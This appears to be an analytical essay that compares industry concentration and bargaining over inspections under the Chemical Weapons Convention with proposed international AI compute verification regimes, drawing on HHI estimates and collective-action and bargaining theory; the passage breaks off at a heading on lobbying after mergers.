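# Industry concentration and bargaining over verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and AI compared

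## Who would be inspected: the chemical industry and the AI industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is an international treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Its parties check one another's compliance through a verification regime of declarations, inspections and monitoring. The regime covers commercial companies because nearly all the chemicals used to make these weapons also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint-pen ink, but a single reaction step turns it into mustard agent. A government that wants assurance that another country is not making mustard agent therefore needs someone to inspect plants that probably supply pen makers.

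Several groups of researchers have proposed verification regimes for advanced AI, some of them modelled on the CWC. When diplomats wrote the CWC, tens of thousands of plants worldwide made chemicals, and their owners dealt with governments mostly through trade associations. Advanced AI depends on a handful of companies that make chips, own data centres or build models, and most are big enough to deal with governments directly. Economists would call the AI industry more concentrated, meaning that a few firms hold a larger share of its output or capacity. To understand how concentration affects bargaining over inspections, we first need to know who would be inspected and on what terms.

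### What the treaty requires of private plants

Arms control barely affected private firms before the 1990s. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technology, is the best guide to how that changed. An annex to the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by their value for weapons and the size of their legitimate market. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents, such as sarin, and the ingredients used in the last stage of making them. It hardly affects business, and in the United States it covered only a few makers of toxic anticancer drugs. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with real commercial uses, and a further category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

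A firm whose yearly quantity of a regulated chemical passes a first threshold must file a declaration. Past a second threshold, it must also accept routine inspections. These are scheduled or randomly selected visits to declared sites, made without an accusation of wrongdoing. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international agency in The Hague.

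| Class | Firm declares above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: potential agents, key ingredients | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: old agents and bulk ingredients | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes (30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

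For Schedule 2 plants, unless both agree to do without one, the government and the OPCW also write a facility agreement that sets out in advance what inspectors may do at the site. No site in these three classes receives more than two routine inspections a year. Schedule 3 and the residual class also have an annual ceiling for each country, which is the lower of 20 visits or three visits plus 5 per cent of its declared sites. The ceiling is therefore 20 for any country with 340 or more sites. A country with 10,000 such sites receives at most 20 visits, the same as a country with 400, so each of its sites has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of inspection in a given year.

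Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but a state that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site. To limit what these inspections reveal, managed access lets the host shroud equipment or keep inspectors from anything sensitive that is unrelated to chemical weapons, as long as it still shows that it complies. The Office of Technology Assessment expected few challenge inspections at commercial plants, because a government would be unlikely to use one on a site that routine inspectors could already visit.

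Chemical companies worried mainly about trade secrets. Some inspectors would come from countries with rival chemical industries, and a reactor's layout or operating conditions can be valuable to a competitor. The study judged that inspections would add only slightly to the risk, since there are many other ways to spy on a company, and that preparation could contain it. Companies also worried about paperwork. At one manufacturer with some 50,000 employees, about 1,700 people already spent most of their time meeting regulators' demands for data, and an extra report would burden a small firm more than a large one.

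Staying outside the treaty would also have hurt American chemical companies, because the CWC restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that do not join. *Industry, business support CWC* cites an industry estimate that staying out would put $500 million to $600 million a year of the companies' two-way trade at risk. A White House working group issued this fact sheet during the Senate's 1997 ratification debate, and the Federation of American Scientists has preserved it. Firms stood to lose something whether or not the United States joined, so their interest lay in the details of the rules.

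### How far the inspections reached

The United States had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants in 1993, about a third of world capacity, with at least 25 in every state. Early estimates suggested that the treaty would affect most of them. Between 200 and 300 plants handled enough of a Schedule 2 chemical to pass the threshold, about 1,000 made enough of a Schedule 3 chemical, and at least 10,000 fell into the residual class.

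The 1997 estimates were much smaller. The administration expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 American companies. More than 90 per cent of them would do little more than fill in a two-page form once a year, and only about 140 would probably face routine inspections. The officials who gave these figures wanted senators to see a light burden. They also counted companies, while the 1993 figures count plants, and a large chemical company could run more than 150 production sites, so the two sets of figures do not directly conflict. On either count, inspectors would visit only a small part of the industry that the declarations covered.

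The US government did not know exactly which companies it would regulate, and no one had yet compiled a national register of them. In early 1993 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars in five cities, and 110 took part. Many small producers had never heard of their obligations, including firms in the custom-chemicals trade, which had about 230 companies, typically with fewer than 100 employees each.

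A plant count overstates how scattered the industry was, because the 180 member companies of the Chemical Manufacturers Association owned more than 90 per cent of US chemical production capacity. The industry had a core of large firms, which had followed the negotiations, and a great many small ones.

### What AI verification proposals would require, and of whom

No treaty yet sends inspectors into AI data centres, so the AI side of the comparison rests on proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals published in 2024 and 2025. Nearly all the measures concern compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide.

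Data-centre owners would bear most of the burden of inspection. Seven of the eight proposals put inspectors on site, and six include challenge inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the simplest version, in which inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras so that declared chips cannot leave unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds network taps to intercept the data that passes between chips and sensors to record things like power use, so that a verifier could check whether the chips did the work their operator declared. This scheme applies only where someone uses thousands of AI chips for months, so it exempts small users.

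Four of the eight proposals would require chip designers to change their products, because they rely on functions inside the chip, such as location verification, which confirms where a chip is operating, or activity logs for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues note that existing chips without adequate security might need replacing, which would be expensive for their owners.

Six proposals call for tracking chips from production onwards, and three call for sending inspectors into the chip factories. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient is harsher, because any factory whose output nobody can track has to stop production.

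Model developers would declare their training runs, and a verifier would re-run samples of the work to check that the results match. Four proposals also require an authority's approval before training begins, and two involve licences for developers or users. Staff could face interviews and would have protected channels for whistleblowing. Developers risk the theft of the model itself, along with its data and code, all of which a thief could copy in full. To reduce that risk, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose in *Verification for International AI Governance* a data centre that both sides have checked and trust, where computations can run without exposing their contents. This would protect developers' secrets in roughly the way that shrouding a reactor protects those of a chemical plant.

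Much of this hardware does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to get around the chip-based and device-based checks until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An AI regime set up soon would therefore rely on in-person inspections, the part of AI verification most like the CWC, and the firms that own the inspected buildings would matter most.

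In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. Its first layer would be continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and its second would be site visits, including routine ones to "top-tier facilities". They also list reasons for caution. Arms-control inspectors earn 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, while senior engineers at the firms they would inspect earn perhaps 500,000 to 3 million. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, while the CWC's procedures have stayed largely the same since 1997.

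Their third caution is that sarin has no civilian use, while a cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because most routine CWC inspections concern chemicals that also have civilian uses, such as thiodiglycol. Their stronger point is that chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which no laboratory sample can settle.

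### How concentrated each layer is

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in a market. A market with a single firm scores 100² = 10,000, and one with a hundred equal firms scores 100 × 1² = 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one very large firm scores higher than a market with several mid-sized firms, even when the top five firms hold the same combined share in both. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated and those between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated.

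Take the ownership of AI compute, the layer that site inspections would hit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the work of a research institute that estimates chip sales and holdings, Google owned about 25 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five big American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the companies with the largest data-centre fleets) together held 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by a later Epoch AI count. Meta's share was roughly 10 per cent, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it. That leaves 36 points for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If those three split them equally, the sum runs:

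25² + 10² + 12² + 12² + 12² = 625 + 100 + 432 = 1,157.

If instead one of the three nearly matched Google and the other two were small (24, 6 and 6 per cent), the total would be 1,373. Other owners add little. Even all of China's companies, counted as one owner with 5 per cent, would add only 25. The index is therefore roughly 1,150 to 1,400, which is moderate concentration. An index this low is a good reason not to treat "the AI industry" as a monopoly, even though five firms hold 71 per cent.

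Koopmanschap and Barten describe a series of chokepoints in the chip supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chips designed by Nvidia make up most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and Google's own chips account for about a fifth.

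Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the latest estimates of developers' computing power, measured in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 996,000 and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 615,000, all with wide margins of error. Together, these frontier developers, which build the most capable models, probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation worldwide. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, scientific models and other uses.

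| Layer | Basis of the estimate | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | one firm | 10,000 |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC with at least nine-tenths | above 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | three firms; lowest possible value, with equal shares | at least 3,333 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia above 50 per cent, Google about 20 | at least 2,900 |
| Frontier developers | the five, as shares of their own total | about 2,200 |
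| Ownership of AI compute | five hyperscalers with 71 per cent | about 1,150 to 1,400 |
| All use of AI compute | the same five developers, as shares of some 16 million H100-equivalents in operation | at least 325 |
| US chemicals, early 1990s | 180 firms with 90 per cent; lowest possible value, with equal shares | at least 45 |

The two rows on use describe the same five companies. Their index is about 2,200 if the market is frontier AI and may be as low as 325 if it is everything that people do with AI chips. An agreement on the most capable models would face a tight group, and an agreement on AI computation in general would face something much more like the chemical industry. (The chemical figure is a floor. The real one was higher because the 180 firms differed in size, but it would take something like a single firm with 30 per cent to bring it near 1,000.)

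The minimum size of cluster covered by the rules matters as much as the layer of the industry they apply to. Koopmanschap and Barten cite evidence that satellites can reliably spot data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, enough for at most 2,000 clusters of that size, which is close to the number of American companies that officials expected the CWC to cover. Harack and colleagues set a lower threshold, on the pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to spread training over many small sites at little cost. Under such a rule, a handful of firms would still be the largest hosts, but inspectors would also have to deal with many smaller ones.

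It is easier to identify who owns AI chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them, but had identified the facilities for only 15 per cent. It would be easy to bring most of the owners into a meeting, but nobody outside the companies could list the sites to inspect.

AI data centres, unlike most chemical plants, often hold secrets that their owners don't know. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented compute as belonging to the cloud company that provides it, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. An inspector at an Amazon or Microsoft site could therefore be looking at an Anthropic or OpenAI training run, and the site's owner and its tenant, who have different concerns, would both want a say in the terms of inspection. SpaceXAI rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic,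 a direct competitor.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of compute at the end of 2025, so they hardly affect measures of concentration. Leaving them out raises the five hyperscalers' share to about 75 per cent and the index from about 1,160 to about 1,280. But they matter as much as any other firms to a treaty. Scher and Thiergart frame verification as the question of how the United States and China could each check on the other, and a regime that inspected only American firms would cover only half of that.

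The 5 per cent figure is also uncertain because it leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, so an agreement that relied on Nvidia's designs to make chips verifiable would miss a growing part of the Chinese stock.

### Leverage, carve-outs and blocking

Concentration could affect the bargaining in three ways, and they need separate treatment because evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

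Industry concentration affects leverage, or how much a firm can extract in return for cooperating. Leverage depends on each party's outside option, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. A custom-chemicals maker with 80 employees had nothing that negotiators in Geneva needed. A company that owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, or designs most of the chips, has sites, expertise and engineering effort that a regime could not easily replace. But a government can watch and press five firms far more easily than it can find 2,000, so it is not obvious in advance which side concentration helps.

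Concessions can take two forms. A category exemption covers every firm that meets a stated description, while a firm-specific carve-out gives an exemption or special term to one named firm. The CWC has a category exemption for plants that make only pure hydrocarbons, which keeps oil refineries out of the residual class, whoever owns them. Treaties can also name individual firms' sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, let Soviet inspectors into two particular American factories. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, for thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk while their counterparts watched a Hercules company plant in Utah.

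In a concentrated industry, a rule that defines a category can be hard to tell apart from one that names firms. The category "makers of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines" has one member. Suppose a rule had applied to developers that used at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. On Epoch's central estimates, it would have covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and missed Meta by 4,000 H100-equivalents, although Meta's true figure could be anywhere from about 600,000 to 1.6 million. A lobbyist for Meta could argue over the threshold instead of asking for an exemption by name.

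A large enough firm can block an inspection regime by refusing to take part. Each regime has a coverage threshold, the share of an industry's capacity that it must cover to work, and a firm is pivotal if its refusal alone would take coverage below that threshold. If inspections had to cover 80 per cent of the world's AI compute, Google would be pivotal, because only 75 per cent would remain without it. Meta would not be pivotal at that threshold, but it would be at 92 per cent. At 95 per cent, China's companies would be too if they acted together. None of the 140 American chemical companies that expected inspectors was close to being pivotal.

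Firms do not sign treaties, and a state that has joined one can legislate over the companies on its territory. In practice, a firm that wanted to resist inspection would have to sue, lobby against ratification, cooperate slowly or move capacity to a country outside the agreement. A firm can have a pivotal share of the industry on paper and still find that none of these options is worth using.

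## What bargaining theory predicts for few firms and for many

A firm that does not want inspectors can lobby for milder rules, refuse to take part, or make itself hard to punish. Economists and political scientists have theories about when each tactic works, which differ on whether concentration helps the firm. The worked examples below use invented numbers to show how each effect works, not to estimate its size.

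### Who pays for the lobby

A milder inspection rule benefits every firm it covers, including firms that did nothing to obtain it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that for this reason the members of a large group will not work for their common interest, even when they agree on what it is, unless someone forces them to or rewards them separately for helping. Each member who contributes gets only a small share of the resulting benefit, and could get the same benefit from other members' efforts without contributing.

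Suppose a milder rule would save an industry 100 in total, and winning it takes a lobbying campaign that costs 5. If the industry has five firms with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, and savings are proportional to share, even the smallest firm saves 10, so any of the five would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If the industry has 1,000 equal firms, each saves only 0.1. Fifty firms splitting the cost would just break even, so the campaign needs at least 51 contributors, and each of them would do better still if another firm paid instead.

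Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to pay its full cost alone. He called a group "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. In an intermediate group, nobody would pay the full cost alone, but members notice who is paying. Olson thought theory could not predict whether such a group would cooperate. Larger groups also cost more to organise, because someone has to find the members, bargain with them over who pays what, and staff an office.

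In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) used *k* for the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain by cooperating even if nobody else does. In the example, *k* is 1 for the five firms and 51 for the thousand. Schelling pointed out that the members of such a coalition gain, but those who stay outside gain more. So even if 51 firms have a reason to act together, they may not do so. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *The Free Rider Problem*, the smaller group has its own collective-action problem, and its members may also resent those who benefit without contributing.

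The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that *k* mattered, not the size of the group. According to study notes on adambrown.info, he argued in *Collective Action* that Olson had confused two ways of sorting groups, one by whether any member gains enough to act and the other by the number of members. The two often go together, but they don't have to. If another 1,000 firms joined the industry in the example and each also saved 0.1, *k* would still be 51, and there would be twice as many firms to recruit from. Having more firms hurt in the original example only because they split a fixed total, which left each with a smaller stake.

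This correction matters for the chemical industry, which looks latent if we count plants but not if we count owners. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's 180 members each held about half a per cent of American capacity, on average. On the invented figures, a firm of that size would save 0.5, so 11 of them together could profitably pay for the campaign. No chemical company had anything like Google's share of AI compute, but a committee of large producers could have run the industry's lobbying. By this mechanism, chemicals and AI differ less than a comparison of 20,000 plants with five hyperscalers suggests.

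Olson thought that most industries were like this. He cited the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's count of 421 trade associations in the metal-products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members and the median had between 24 and 50. Another political scientist, V. O. Key, found that in almost half of trade associations a handful of members paid nearly half the cost. Many associations also gave members trade statistics, credit references or technical advice, so a firm had a reason to join even if it expected to benefit from the lobbying without joining. These figures show that small groups of firms organise, but not whether they win. Economists have since tested that by comparing lobbying records with industry structure.

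Olson did not believe that business as a whole had unusual power. The National Association of Manufacturers claimed to speak for all American manufacturing, but about 5 per cent of its members provided about half its money, and it often failed to stop laws it opposed. Olson expected an industry to do well on narrow questions, where it was usually the only organised group, and less well on national questions, where labour unions and other large groups were organised too. If he was right, an industry facing inspection should have more influence over thresholds and notice periods than over whether there is a treaty.

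The theory also predicts which exemptions firms will seek. Olson distinguished goods that more firms can share without loss, such as a tax cut for the whole industry, from goods that one firm enjoys at another's expense, such as sales at a high price. A category exemption is mostly shareable, so a firm that wants one welcomes allies and will naturally work through a trade association. A firm-specific carve-out is worth more if competitors don't have it, but only a firm with a large stake will pay for one alone. Olson described such a firm as a "group of one", which can hire former officials and lawyers to get what it wants. We should expect firms in a concentrated industry to ask for more firm-specific terms, and firms in a dispersed industry to ask for more category exemptions.

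### When one refusal is enough

A lobbying campaign can succeed without most of the firms that benefit from it, but an inspection regime may fail if that many firms stay out. Schelling's paper explains why with two examples about whalers. If whalers want a lighthouse, they need only enough contributors to spread the cost. If they want to limit the catch, success depends on how many whalers remain outside the agreement, because enough unrestrained ones will make everyone else's restraint pointless.

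Inspections are more like the catch limit. With a coverage threshold of *T*, a firm with share *s* is pivotal if *s* is greater than 1 − *T*. The table applies this condition to the five firms above and to an industry of 1,000 equal firms.

| Coverage threshold | Share needed to block alone | Which of the five firms can block alone | Refusals needed among 1,000 equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | more than 5% | all five | 51 |
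| 90% | more than 10% | those with 30, 25, 20 and 15% | 101 |
| 75% | more than 25% | the one with 30% | 251 |
| 60% | more than 40% | none | 401 |

At a 90 per cent threshold, four of the five firms can each block the regime alone, while 101 of the 1,000 small firms would have to refuse together to block it. They would face Olson's problem again, since each would prefer to leave the refusing to others. At 75 per cent, only the largest of the five firms can block alone, but any two of the other four can block together unless they are the two smallest.

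A firm that can block the regime can demand something for joining. Olson thought that an indispensable holdout could "bargain for bribes" and might get most of the gain from cooperation. But if several firms can each block the regime, they can all try this. Suppose the regime is worth 100 to the governments that want it. If only one firm can block it, that firm could demand 60 and the regime would still be worth having. If four firms can each block it and each demands 30, the total is 120 and the governments should give up. Olson likewise expected groups to fail when every member is indispensable.

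Firms and governments may not settle for less even if they foresee this problem. In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, Ray and Vohra (2001) studied a model in which everyone has complete information and can sign binding contracts. They found that even under these conditions, which are very favourable to agreement, everyone cooperates only in some cases. An industry with several firms that can each block an agreement may therefore be harder to bring into a regime than one with a single dominant firm.

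All of this depends on the threshold, and 90 per cent may be too lax for AI. A regime that covered 90 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025 would have missed about as much compute as Google DeepMind used. A regime meant to stop anyone from secretly training a frontier model would need to cover much more, perhaps 99 per cent, and then any firm with more than 1 per cent of the world's compute would be pivotal. A rule that left more room for undeclared computing could tolerate more absences, so fewer firms could block it.

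Being pivotal matters only where joining is voluntary or the law needs the firm's consent. A firm required by statute to admit inspectors can break the law, but its plants remain covered, and the state can fine it or get a court order. Companies can leave a voluntary code, and they also have a kind of veto over work that nobody else can do. A legislature could order a chip designer to build location verification into its products, but it could not easily do the engineering itself if the designer delayed.

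The calculation fits states better than firms because treaties are voluntary for states. The five big American hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, so any regime that must cover more than 29 per cent needs the United States. This does not give any of the five companies a veto over the treaty, but each has a reason to influence the US government, which has one. That influence depends partly on how much the government would lose by overruling them.

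### When the state can force the issue

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to calculate the terms of a bargain. He argued that two parties who can both gain from a deal will settle on the terms that maximise the product of their gains. Each party's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get without one. He derived this rule from a few conditions that he thought any reasonable settlement should meet, such as that no other terms would make both parties better off.

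Suppose a state wants to inspect a firm, and write *b* for the burden of the inspections on the firm. To keep things simple, say that inspections are worth the same amount, *b*, to the state. If the firm refuses, the state imposes a penalty that costs the firm *p*. Punishing the firm costs the state *e*, and no inspection takes place. By settling, the firm gains *p* − *b*, because it bears the inspections and escapes the penalty. The state gains *b* + *e*, because it gets the inspections and saves the cost of punishment. The Nash solution is the value of *b* that maximises

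(*p* − *b*)(*b* + *e*).

The derivative with respect to *b* is *p* − *e* − 2*b*, which is zero when

*b* = (*p* − *e*)/2.

If the penalty is 10 and punishing the firm costs the state 2, the firm accepts a burden of 4. If punishing the firm costs the state 8, the burden falls to 1. When *e* reaches 10, the firm accepts no burden, and above 10 *b* is negative, so the state pays the firm. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *p* or *e* for a chemical company or an AI developer.

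Concentration probably matters most through its effect on *e*, the cost to the state of punishing a firm. Punishing a small custom-chemicals maker takes an official and perhaps a court. Shutting down a cloud company that hospitals, banks and part of the government rely on for computing would seriously damage the economy, and governments rescued large banks in 2008 partly to avoid such damage. Two firms with the same legal obligations and the same penalty could therefore end up with very different inspections.

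The firm's loss, *p*, can include much more than a fine. American chemical companies stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out of the CWC. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI verification might let the United States replace broad export bans with checks on how foreign buyers use their chips, which would give chip companies a reason to want verification. But a firm that can move its data centres or customers to a country outside the agreement has less to lose by refusing. If moving cuts *p* from 10 to 4 while *e* stays at 2, the burden drops from 4 to 1.

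The outcome also depends on whether firms bargain one at a time. Suppose that when one of five equal firms refuses, its competitors can take over its work, so punishing it costs the state only 2. Each firm then accepts a burden of 4. If all five refuse together, nobody can replace them, and punishing them all might cost the state 40 rather than 10. Against a combined penalty of 50, they would accept a total burden of (50 − 40)/2 = 5, or 1 each. A trade association that kept its members united could therefore greatly reduce their burden. If Olson's argument holds, five firms would find it much easier to stay united than 2,000 would.

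A firm may not believe the state's threat, though, because once the firm has refused, the state in this example gains nothing by punishing it and loses *e*. A statute that makes the penalty automatic would help. A dispersed industry is also easier to threaten than a single company in this respect, because a government that faces 2,000 companies can punish one to deter the rest.

A firm's exaggerations may also be easier to detect in an industry with many firms. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) distinguishes lying about the facts from purely tactical bluffs. A firm can do the first by exaggerating what inspections would cost it. A regulator with 140 chemical plants to visit can compare one plant's claims with those of similar plants, whereas a regulator with five firms, each with its own chips and data-centre designs, has much less to compare. But size does not always give a firm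 an advantage. In Schelling's example of a market with a few sellers of unequal size, setting the price for the whole market can be an unprofitable job that the small firms avoid and the large one has to do.

### Fewer firms to watch

Many AI governance researchers see concentration as an opportunity for governments. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), the usual source for this view, lists four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent: large clusters are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, chips are easy to count, and a few companies control the supply.

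Sastry and colleagues think concentration strengthens the other three. If one manufacturer makes nearly all advanced chips, a government can count them at its factories, before they disperse. A buyer refused by the main suppliers has nowhere else to go, because new suppliers are very hard to create. The machines that print the finest circuits took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Because so much AI development runs on rented chips, Sastry and colleagues also suggest that governments require cloud companies to identify their customers and report very large computing jobs, which would reveal developers who own no chips.

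Concentration could also make it easier to notice when a firm is cheating or free-riding. Olson argued that a group's ability to cooperate depends heavily on whether members notice what the others do. If one of five companies stopped filing declarations, the other four would probably find out, and they would have a commercial reason to complain and the lawyers to do it well. A small producer among thousands could stop filing for years without any competitor knowing.

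An inspection agency can partly make up for the low visibility of each firm in a large industry. Olson accepted that an organisation could make its members' contributions more visible by publicising them, although he knew of no group that had done much more than improve information. Declarations and inspections do improve information, so the CWC's reporting rules can give thousands of firms some of the visibility that five firms would have without such rules.

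Sastry and colleagues' ratings of different parts of AI development suggest that concentration alone does little to help verification. They rate both trained models and compute "high" for concentration, but they rate models "low" for how easy they are to detect and quantify. Even if only a few companies train the best models, anyone with a copy of one can run it on a small number of chips. Concentration helps with chips because they are also physical objects that take a long time to make.

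Concentration also reduces the number of companies inspectors must deal with by more than the number of sites they must visit. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023, and companies have built many more since. Inspectors could manage a list of that length, but they would spend most of their time travelling to sites, counting chips and checking records. Dealing with five owners of 30 sites each, rather than 150 owners of one site each, would spare them only some of the correspondence and legal work.

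A treaty that applied to smaller developers would lose much of the advantage of bargaining with few firms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) repeats the case for regulating compute because its supply chain is concentrated, and reviews proposed treaties that regulate models above some amount of training computation. The thresholds it reports range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. The lowest and highest thresholds would apply to the same few chip makers, but the lowest would cover many more developers, most of which have no compliance department or lobbyist.

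Critics of compute governance worry that firms would instead influence the regulator. Sastry and colleagues report objections that licences for large-scale computing could keep out competitors, centralise power and let the licensed firms capture the regulator. They add that a government that collects commercially sensitive information about compute also becomes a target for spies. A regulator with only five firms to supervise may depend on them for technical knowledge and future employees, so having few firms could make the regulator easier to influence, even though it makes the firms easier to watch.

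The supply may not stay concentrated, either. Chinese companies have a strong incentive to build their own supply chain while American export controls are in place, although Sastry and colleagues note that some observers think China was already doing so before the controls. Using the suppliers' position against a buyer gives that buyer a reason to find other suppliers, so a regime that depended on today's chokepoints might weaken them over time.

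### How an industry can help its government abroad

A government that negotiates a treaty has to persuade both other governments and its own legislature. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). His central idea is the "win-set", the set of all agreements that would get enough support at home to be ratified. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

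Suppose two governments are negotiating how many inspections a year each will accept, with the same number for both. The foreign government could ratify any number from 4 to 12, and the home government could ratify any number up to 12 if its industry did not object. If the industry persuades the legislature to reject anything above 6, the range of possible agreements shrinks from 4–12 to 4–6. A home negotiator who wants few inspections can then truthfully say that the legislature would reject a higher number, and the foreign government has to choose between at most 6 inspections and no treaty. A powerful industry can thus strengthen its government's bargaining position.

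Too much industry opposition can also prevent a treaty. If the industry persuades the legislature to reject anything above 3 inspections a year, the win-sets no longer overlap and there is no treaty. The opposition also helps the government only if the government wanted a low number in the first place. It would handicap a negotiator who thinks that security requires 10 inspections a year.

A concentrated industry could make the constraint either more or less believable. Foreign diplomats can easily find out what five well-known companies think, and may take their opposition more seriously than that of a trade association with hundreds of members who disagree among themselves. But Putnam also noted that governments can widen a win-set with side-payments to the people whose support they need. Five companies are easier to satisfy than thousands, so the foreign government might reasonably ask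 why the home government doesn't just buy them off.

A dispersed industry can draw on local voters when a treaty comes up for ratification. Every American state had chemical plants, so every senator who voted on the CWC had chemical workers among their constituents. A concentrated industry can also spread its sites widely, but the owners of a few large sites can't rely on local voters in the same way.

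### Rival firms and rival states

Most of these models assume that all firms in an industry have the same interest in mild inspections. In practice, firms compete with each other. If every firm must spend 1 a year on compliance, that is a minor expense for a company with sales of 1,000 but could put one with sales of 10 out of business. The larger company might support the rule, and might even ask for a stricter one, because it would lose less than its competitors.

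Competition also makes it harder for firms to refuse together. The example in which five firms cut their burden from 4 to 1 assumes that they all refuse. Each could do better by making a separate deal with the government and taking the customers of any firm that the government shut down. A named exemption for one company would give its competitors a reason to report it, oppose it or demand the same. Olson's work on price-fixing applies better here than his work on lobbying, because in a price-fixing ring each firm needs the others' cooperation and also wants their sales.

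Some AI companies rent computing power from their competitors. Such a developer might want strict inspection of a competitor's training runs but oppose a rule that delayed work at the data centres it rents from that competitor.

The models also treat the state as if it only wanted inspections and disliked paying for them. But states also want security, and Baker and colleagues point out that a state that restrains itself while others don't may end up at a strategic disadvantage. Companies can use this fear. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists defeated a push for AI regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict safety rules would cause America to lose its lead to China. They also note that the Chinese government retreated from stricter proposals amid discussion of the idea that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. In the Nash example,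 this kind of argument raises *e* for every company, including small ones, without any change in market shares.

A crisis could weaken a large company's bargaining position. Baker and colleagues compare AI with the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, when states cooperated quickly on matters that had seemed out of reach. After a serious accident, a legislature might see little downside to punishing a large company, and a company that had refused inspections the year before would have much less bargaining power.

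States also have their own secrets in private buildings. If a cloud company runs military work in one of its data centres, its government may keep foreign inspectors out even if the company has no objection.

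## What lobbying data show about concentrated industries

If Olson was right, an industry with few firms should find it easier to pay for lobbying, and its largest firms should more often ask for terms of their own. American records allow a rough test, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to report who pays them, how much, and which issues they lobby on. The studies that use these reports cover mergers and tariffs, not inspections, and they measure firms' spending much better than its effects.

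### Lobbying after a merger

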